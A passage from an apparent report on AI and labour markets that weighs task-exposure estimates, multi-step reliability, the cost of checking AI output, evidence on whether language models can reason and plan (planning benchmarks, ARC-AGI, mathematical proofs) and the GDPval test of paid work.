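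Forecasts therefore depend heavily on how much weight they give to software that nobody has built. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave indirect exposure half weight. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the results with other weights. At half weight, 36 million Americans work in occupations with an exposure score above one-half. The number falls to 5.5 million if indirect exposure gets no weight and rises to 74 million if it gets full weight. They say that no data can settle the right weight. That is true for measuring exposure today, but for a forecast of 2030 the question is partly factual, because it depends on whether developers will have built the software by then.

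They also had seven newer models rate the tasks again, assuming an up-to-date agent that can browse the web and use office software. The models had to base each rating on the most time-consuming part of the task. The models put 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the indirect category, compared with 41 percent in GPT-4's original ratings, and six of the seven found more direct exposure than GPT-4 did. In a version adjusted to fit records of AI use, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

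Exposure estimates also depend on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the original instructions to three recent models and got average exposures from 14 to 51 percent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk and another rated 51 percent that way. A more basic problem is that the ratings may mostly reflect whether a job involves mental work. Sudhanshu Rai finds that this is largely true of GPT-4's scores, which would make them a poor guide to which desk jobs AI affects most.

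Even a perfect rating would leave out most of what substitution requires, because AI can halve the time a worker spends on a task without being able to do the task alone. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated prescribing allergy medicine as indirectly exposed, but noted that a person still has to make the final decision.

### Observed exposure

Records of use avoid some of this guesswork. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026), the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined the ratings with data on the use of Claude in August and November 2025. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as directly or indirectly exposed and it appears at least 100 times in work-related use. It gets a score of 1 if people hand it over completely, 0.5 if they use Claude only for help, and something in between if they do both. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores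 in each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers are in occupations with none. Observed exposure is 33 percent in computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, although the ratings put their potential exposure at 94 percent. Korinek and colleagues average observed exposure across the economy and get 14 percent of tasks, with 22 percent in mental work such as management, sales and office jobs, and 1 percent in other occupations.

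The 14 percent is larger than the share of American work that people do with AI, because a task can pass the threshold even if most workers who perform it never use AI. Korinek and colleagues therefore multiply the figure by an adoption share of 10 percent for mid-2026, which means AI takes part in about 1.4 percent of all work.

As a measure of ability, 14 percent is probably too low. It leaves out rarely used applications and every AI system except Claude, and it gives assistance only half weight. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory saw no use of Claude for authorising drug refills, although a language model could speed up that task. They say legal constraints and the need for human checks may help explain such gaps. The rating filter also scores any task that raters in 2023 thought AI couldn't help with as zero, however much people use AI for it now. This applies to about 44 percent of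 tasks, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Those tasks account for only 3 percent of Claude use so far, but the filter could hide progress later.

However, AI doesn't always succeed at the tasks people use it for. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and that the ranking of exposed jobs changes when success rates are included.

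### The abilities a whole job requires

Workers combine several abilities that task descriptions rarely mention. For broad substitution, AI would need most of these abilities, or firms would have to reorganise work to require fewer of them.

| Ability | Meaning | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | Drawing conclusions that build on earlier ones | An accountant traces a gap between two ledgers through a dozen transactions to one wrong entry |
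| Planning under constraints | Choosing and ordering actions so that they respect every limit | A ward manager covers all shifts without exceeding anyone's legal working hours |
| Noticing and repairing one's own errors | Seeing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and fixing it | A programmer realises that yesterday's change broke the payment page and corrects it |
| Learning on the job | Keeping what experience teaches and using it later | A new account manager learns which clients want a phone call before an invoice |
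| Handling unfamiliar situations | Acting sensibly where no rule or past case fits | An insurance adjuster gets a claim for a kind of damage the policy never anticipated |
| Judging what is worth doing | Choosing goals and dropping poor ones | A product manager cancels a feature that few customers would use |
| Physical skill | Moving and handling things in varied surroundings | An electrician runs cable through the walls of an old house |

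The need for physical skill limits how much work software alone can take over. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) that 44 percent of O\*NET tasks require a body. Korinek and colleagues leave out robotics and cap the share of work AI can affect at 62 percent, the share of American employees in mental occupations. These are different measures, but both imply that AI without capable robots would leave about two-fifths of work to people.

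### Reliability over many steps

AI can be good at every part of a long task and still usually fail at the whole. Suppose a task has *n* steps that all have to be right, and an agent gets each one right independently with probability *p*. It completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. At 99 percent per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, it completes the task 90 percent of the time.

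| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Longest task with 50% success | Longest task with 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of single steps understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point to the score on such a test, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

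The arithmetic also works with time instead of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent that has the same risk of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If the agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it reaches 90 percent only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99 percent on tasks of less than a minute. An agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, can therefore be long at 50 percent but too short at the higher rates needed for work where mistakes are expensive.

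Real errors are not independent, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which models became less accurate after researchers inserted mistakes into the models' earlier work. It also cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which failures tended to begin early but become visible late. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that the assumption of independent errors is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

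Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the simple formula leaves out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states: a run is correct, contains an error that the agent can still fix, or has failed for good. In its example, a correct run picks up an error on 3 percent of steps, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance per step of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, only 5 percent of 100-step runs end without an error. If it has a 50 percent chance of repairing an error at each step, that share rises to 73 percent. The agent makes new mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so an agent that is good at repair can be useful even if it makes mistakes fairly often.

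AI agents commonly fix their own errors while working on a task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks by agents that operate a computer through typed commands. In about 40 percent of these runs, the agent made an error and then fixed it. Because the analysis covers only successful runs, it doesn't show how often agents try to fix an error and fail.

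Checks along the way also help. If an agent does the 100-step task with 99 percent accuracy per step, and a perfect check at the end sends failed attempts back to the start, it needs 273 steps on average. With a check after every ten steps, it repeats only the faulty block and needs about 111. This is worthwhile only if the nine extra checks take little effort.

### Why the cost of checking matters

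*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms divide work between people and AI, treats AI as augmenting the worker if a person verifies its output, and as automating the step if nobody does.

A simple calculation shows when a firm would choose each. Suppose a worker needs *h* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check the AI's version, and redoes the task by hand if the check finds a mistake. If the AI succeeds with probability *s* and costs almost nothing to run, the worker spends on average

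*c* + (1 − *s*)*h*

hours. For a one-hour task with a 12-minute check and 90 percent success, that is 18 minutes. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it may for a legal argument that someone has to research again from scratch, AI saves almost nothing.

Without the check, the firm saves *c* hours but bears the full cost of each mistake. If an undetected mistake costs as much as *L* hours of work, automation is cheaper when

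(1 − *s*)(*L* − *h*) < *c*

Suppose AI succeeds at the same one-hour task 99 percent of the time. If a mistake loses the firm ten hours, checking takes 12 minutes and prevents an average loss of about five, so the firm drops the check. If a mistake loses 100 hours, checking prevents an average loss of about an hour, so the firm keeps the worker. At 99.9 percent success, that loss falls to six minutes, less than checking takes, and the firm automates even this task. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn augmentation into automation, at a point that depends on how large the losses from mistakes are in that line of work.

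Firms can also use one check to cover more work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models AI performing several neighbouring steps in a row while a person checks only the last result, so a longer chain needs no more checking than a short one. But a longer chain is more likely to contain an error. Suppose each step takes a worker one minute, the check takes five, and the worker redoes the whole chain after a failure. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the best chain has about 25 steps and saves 58 percent of the worker's time. At 99.9 percent, it has about 73 steps and saves 86 percent.

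### General ability or many narrow ones

Researchers disagree about whether AI needs human-like general ability to have large economic effects. Some think it can have them by taking on one task at a time, as long as the results are easy to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink base their version of this view on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to repeat whatever earned a high score. They regard this method as the main source of recent progress. Developers can use it for any task they can simulate and score, even if the model could not do the rest of the job. Where the score is objective, the model can also outperform the best human workers.

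They had a language model rate how suitable each O\*NET task is for such training, using eight criteria that include how objectively the result can be verified and how cheaply the setting can be simulated. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76 out of 100, and payroll clerks and tax preparers scored above 70. Power plant operators and railway conductors also scored high, although their work involves little text and ordinary exposure ratings put them low. Chief executives scored low, although ordinary exposure ratings put them high.

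These ratings estimate what AI could learn and don't measure what it has learned. They also show a weakness in the argument, because ease of verification was one of the two lowest-scoring criteria across all tasks, along with task variability (how much a task differs from one case to the next). Much office work is digital and produces a document that someone could inspect, but people may still disagree about whether the document is good.

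Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a job is more than its listed tasks. Task lists, they say, leave out knowledge that workers can't fully put into words, relationships and trust, and the links between tasks. Eloundou and colleagues had conceded that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs don't really break down into tasks. Lund and colleagues also point out that the AI raters in Yin and colleagues' study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. This disagreement shows that such jobs are hard to rate, but it doesn't show that AI would fail at them.

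Records of AI use support this more directly. Of the 1,288 tasks with observed Claude use in Mouchel and colleagues' data, 24 percent score as not exposed at all on their adjusted index. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping, but most of the time goes to other work. People use AI for part of the task and do the rest themselves.

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that some human work will remain however good the models become. Rules, products and customers keep changing, so an AI system that works well today gradually becomes less reliable, and people have to evaluate it, handle exceptions and update it. The paper estimates that this upkeep will occupy 5 to 7 percent of labour in the long run. Both conclusions assume that only people can do the upkeep. An AI that learned on the job and coped with unfamiliar situations could do much of it, and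 the paper doesn't show that AI can't acquire those abilities.

How much AI saves depends partly on how firms can arrange the work. If 20 steps that AI can do come one after another, a single check may cover them all. If they alternate with steps that need a person's judgement, the firm may need 20 checks and 20 handovers. Two jobs with the same exposure score can therefore offer very different savings. AI probably needs only narrow abilities to produce the gains in forecasts that add up savings on existing tasks. To do nearly all work, as other forecasts assume, it must also do tasks whose results are hard to score.

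On the task-by-task view, AI will take over work roughly in order of how easy the work is to check. Employment in payroll or data entry would shrink even while AI still performed badly in unfamiliar situations, and the economic effect would grow with each new type of task that developers trained it to do. If context and judgement connect the tasks in a job, workers in exposed occupations will use AI more and more but mostly keep their jobs, and AI's results on separate tasks will poorly predict how many people firms need. Substitution could then come late and fairly suddenly. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment effects might appear only once AI has reached every task in a job.

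## Whether generative AI can reason and plan

To replace human workers broadly, AI would need, among other abilities, multi-step reasoning and planning. Some well-known AI researchers have argued that language models cannot acquire these abilities because of the way the models work, and that more data and larger models would not change this. If they are right, forecasts in which AI does nearly all mental work are wrong, whatever firms decide about adoption.

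### The sceptics' arguments

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds that language models answer by "approximate retrieval", piecing together something that resembles the answers to similar questions in their training text. This looks like planning as long as the question is familiar. He argues that a model does about the same amount of computation for every token (a word or piece of a word), while a hard planning problem can require a search through millions of combinations. Since the model does no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one, he concludes that it must be recalling an answer rather than searching for one. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), his research group wrote that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". Kambhampati does think language models can be useful for proposing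 plans that a separate, reliable program then checks.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen after an action. People use such a model to compare actions before choosing one. They build it mostly by watching and handling things, and text records little of what they learn that way. On this account, a language model learns what people write about a glass near the edge of a table, but not how far over the edge the glass can go before it falls. LeCun also argues that the risk of error compounds with each token, as it does over many steps of a task. Every token carries a small risk of leading the answer astray, so a model that can't go back will almost certainly go astray if the answer is long enough.

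Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks, the kind of software behind language models, do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail on cases outside it. In one demonstration, he trained a small network to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have worked out the rule "repeat what you see". Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules in addition to neural networks.

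Each argument implies a different kind of failure. If Kambhampati is right, a model should fail when someone rewrites a familiar problem in unfamiliar words. If LeCun is right, it should fail on long chains of actions, and if Marcus is right, it should fail on new kinds of problems.

### How the models changed

These arguments took shape when models learned almost entirely by predicting text and began their answers at once. Developers have since changed both.

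Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, but developers no longer train them only to imitate what people wrote. After pre-training, developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which rewards a model for being right, for example when a program finds that its final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Nobody has to have written down the steps that lead to the answer, so a model can pick up habits such as trying a second method and comparing the results because they work.

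The second change is that models reason for longer before answering. The computation per token stays fixed, but a model can write thousands of tokens and read them back. It can therefore use more computation on a harder problem, which Kambhampati's argument from computing time had ruled out. It can also write that an approach has failed and start again, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin the answer, contrary to what LeCun's argument about errors assumes.

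Many models can also use tools. A model can write a short program to search through a million combinations, run it and read the result, instead of doing the search in words. Whether this counts as the model's own reasoning matters much less to a firm that pays for the result than to a cognitive scientist.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Kambhampati's group built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of problems that tests the retrieval argument directly. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. An example in *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) has four blocks. Block 3 is on block 1, which is on block 4, and block 2 is alone on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. Block 3 is already in the right place, but the hand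 has to move it to reach the blocks below. The shortest plan takes eight steps: lift block 3, put it down, lift block 1, put it down, pick up block 2, stack it on block 4, pick up block 3, and stack it on block 1.

The "mystery" version keeps the logic but changes the words. For instance, picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking it on another becomes "overcome". The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the logical structure, but a model that relies on the many descriptions of stacked blocks in its training text can no longer use them. The gap between a model's scores on the two versions therefore shows how much it depends on familiar wording.

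In 2023, language models failed almost all of the disguised problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that two models, given one worked example, solved only 17 and 1 of 600. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. The researchers worried that o1 might have seen the disguised vocabulary in its training data, so they replaced every name with random letters. o1 still solved 37.3 percent of these problems, while earlier models had solved none.

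That result weakened the retrieval argument but did not settle it, because the problems had only three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Kambhampati's group also reported that Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took nearly two minutes on the version with random names.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) later tested models on 360 new and much harder problems in eight domains, including lift control, deliveries and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners they were compared with had 30 minutes per problem. The disguised version of the problems replaced all names with random strings.

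| System | Solved, plain (of 360) | Solved, disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training probably explains the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove it.

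Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, as a chess player would recognise chess with renamed pieces. The disguise lowered its score from 141 to 134 on the four domains it never recognised, a loss of 5 percent, and from 104 to 97 on the other four, a loss of 7 percent. If its success came from recalling the domains it recognised, the loss should have been much larger on those it never recognised.

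However, Gemini plans better in some domains than in others. The three conventional planners each solved all 45 lift problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 problems and the best planner solved 34. Language models also use far more computing power. The test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners remain well ahead when the task is to find the shortest one. These limits matter little for most business uses, because an agent with tools can translate a scheduling problem into a planner's format and let the planner solve it. Kambhampati recommends a similar division of labour.

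### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a June paper by Apple researchers, argued that reasoning models break down once problems become complex enough. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping the positions of checkers, getting a group across a river in a small boat, and rearranging blocks. The researchers compared pairs of models, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3.

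On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed completely, although they had room to write more.

Critics replied that the test had partly measured something other than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made two main objections. The models had to write out every move, and some solutions were longer than their maximum output. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible because the boat was too small for the number of passengers, and the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving them.

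The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, but it affects only one of the four puzzles. Output limits explain some of the other failures. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At five tokens a move, that is over 160,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. Ten disks need only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, so a failure at that size needs another explanation.

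Small slips could supply it. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong, at random, and never notices:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

The score falls from 77 to 2 percent with four more disks, though the model understands the puzzle equally well throughout. A sudden collapse is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of 2025 could not carry out thousands of steps without an error, but poor evidence that a model can't reason. Random slips don't explain, however, why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. The *Comment* reads this as a sign that they had some awareness of their limits, which is possible but hard to confirm.

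Newer models have a higher breaking point. Several of the valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected have more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729. The breaking point also matters less in paid work than in Apple's test, because a model that can run code needs only a few lines to solve the Tower of Hanoi at any size.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi are old problems that are certainly in models' training data. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, use unpublished problems, so they are more directly relevant to Marcus's argument. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI".

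OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on version 2 of the ARC-AGI test in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 percent by the end of that year. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much smaller systems have improved too. In ARC Prize's yearly competition, where entries have to run offline, the winning score on version 2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

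Version 3 replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random scores poorly. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on an adapted one.

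The two setups differ in what the model can remember. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard setup in July deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also cut off the oldest part. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the "provider adapter", keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. It gives the model no hints about the games.

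These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 38 percent, while the model produced a sixth as many tokens. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model's best scores were 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort tested, so remembering its earlier thinking helped the model more than thinking longer did.

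The adapted score is the better guide to what firms can buy, because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. The standard score measures whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, an ability that is also useful at work. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to pass under the standard settings.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's organisation had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency even after AI could finish the games. People's perfect result in March means that people could solve every game, not that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

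GPT-6 Astra's way of playing is relevant to LeCun's claim about world models. It kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, which control moved what, and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run programs, it wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' movements, and a third to compare the predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs are a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a tiny world with fixed rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) saw this as vindicating his case for explicit symbols, and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

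High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that a model can handle every new situation. Each hidden game is unfamiliar, but developers have known since March what kind of game to expect, and they can practise on the public ones. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way. Customers and colleagues don't have fixed goals, and they don't always respond to the same action in the same way.

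### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem has no published solution for a model to retrieve, so solving one is stronger evidence of original reasoning than solving a puzzle. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent of these and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

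One of the results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced. It states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line. OpenAI's model then proved, in 199 pages, that none have a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with internal versions of Claude to prove the whole hypothesis.

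djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put the wave of results into historical perspective. He ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had seen four.

AI's results in mathematics suggest that the models do more than search fast, though a sceptic could still attribute their success to speed rather than understanding. The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered a version of this idea in August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He observed that AI had used counterexamples to settle almost all of the most famous problems it had solved by then. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all objects of some type, and a fast search might find one. Gowers doubted that this was the whole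 explanation, since models had also proved difficult theorems, and later results support his doubt. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human mathematicians' results over the past decade. Gowers also reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce a flood of results, which did arrive two months later.

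Mathematicians disagree about how original the proofs are. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found an unusual technique of his own in two "deeply creative" solutions to unrelated problems. As Sauer says, human mathematicians also work largely by applying known techniques in new places. This goes well beyond Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, because a proof that only resembled a correct one would fail at its first false step.

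However, OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports an earlier trial in which an AI agent attempted 353 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a stricter test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Before testing, they fixed a list of 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen for difficulty and interest from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each model worked without human help, had a budget of $300 per problem, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and four other models solved none. These results probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct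 argument but fail to translate it into Lean within the budget. But they do show that GPT-6 Astra could not yet reliably solve hard open problems chosen in advance.

The proofs have had little direct economic value so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, an account of the October results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no immediate practical use for any of them, though he expects some of the ideas to have one eventually. The proofs matter for growth forecasts because of what they imply about other kinds of work.

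### Work that no program can check

In every test so far, the result was right or wrong by a clear standard. A program can check a plan, a game has a score, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Business strategies, marketing campaigns and much of ordinary management have no such standard.

Clear standards provide the reward when AI is trained, and afterwards they let people or programs discard failed attempts with little effort. A success rate of 9 percent is therefore a major achievement in mathematics, but in an office it could be worse than not using AI. In the earlier example, a worker needs 12 minutes to check the result of a one-hour task and redoes the task by hand if the result is wrong. With a success rate of 9 percent, the worker would spend 12 minutes checking and on average another 55 minutes redoing the work, for a total of seven minutes more than without AI.

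These results fit Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks well. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, success is easy to observe and depends in a simple way on what one does. Proving a theorem meets the first condition but not the second. Models have now mastered tasks of this kind, which widens the range of work in which AI could outperform good practitioners. Acemoglu's argument still holds for tasks such as diagnosing a persistent cough, where success is hard to observe.

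Some evidence suggests that AI can reason soundly even when a computer can't check its work. Only 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean. The model wrote the rest in mathematical prose, and by 10 October the company had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. A model that could reason soundly only when a program caught its mistakes would have done much worse. But even proofs in prose can be checked more reliably than most reasoning, because experts who read them carefully nearly always agree on whether they work.

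Whether the ability carries over to work with vaguer standards depends on what reinforcement learning teaches. If models learn general habits, such as keeping track of assumptions and going back when something doesn't fit, they should also give better legal advice. If they mainly learn what earns a reward in mathematics and programming, they may reason brilliantly in those fields but remain ordinary in others. Marcus expects something like the second outcome, with the best performance in "verifiable domains" and many problems in open-ended real-world tasks. Proofs and puzzles can't settle which is right, but tests in which qualified people judge the finished work, as clients judge a freelancer's, come closer to doing so.

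### What remains of the sceptical case

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't make long, valid plans | Refuted | Several valid plans of more than 200 steps, without tools |
| They can only reproduce solutions they have seen | Refuted | Proofs of problems that had no known solution |
| They depend on familiar wording | Narrowed | Disguise cost Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% of its solved problems, but GPT-5 lost 26% |
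| Errors build up until a long answer fails | Narrowed | Models can go back and correct themselves, but slips still limit very long tasks |
| They have no model of the world | Narrowed | GPT-6 Astra built working models of small games with fixed rules |
| They fail on problems unlike their training data | Narrowed | Near-perfect scores on hidden games, though of a known type |
| They can't learn how physical things behave from text | Untested here | None of these tests involves physical objects |
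| They reason well only where success is easy to check | Untested here | Every test had a clear standard of success |

The claims that next-word predictors cannot reason or plan have been refuted, so forecasters can no longer use them to rule out the larger economic forecasts in principle.

The untested claims cover much of the economy. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimate that 44 percent of work tasks require a body, which roughly indicates how much work depends on LeCun's point about physical things. The claim about easily checked work applies to an unknown share of the remaining tasks, but it matters more for forecasts of the next few years because most of them leave out robots. If that claim is true, AI could keep producing remarkable proofs and programs while its effect on management, sales and medical judgement stayed modest.

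## Tests on real paid work

Unlike puzzles and proofs, much office work has no right answer, so several research groups have tested AI on work that people had already done for pay and asked people to judge the results.

A model's score on such a test depends on where the designers found the tasks, whose work they compared with the model's, and what they counted as success. A model can succeed because a judge slightly preferred its slides, because a client would have paid for them, or because they met every requirement an employer has. In October 2025, two of these tests produced very different results for the same generation of models. The best model did at least as well as professionals on almost half of the tasks in one test, while the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the tasks in the other.

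### GDPval

The higher score comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, equal to a little under a tenth of American GDP.

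Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders preferring its work or rating it equally good in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent, so Claude Opus 4.1 was more than 2.4 percentage points short of parity.

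A preference also doesn't show whether the losing version was usable, since it may have needed five minutes of editing or been worthless. The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so many of the comparisons were probably close or partly a matter of taste.

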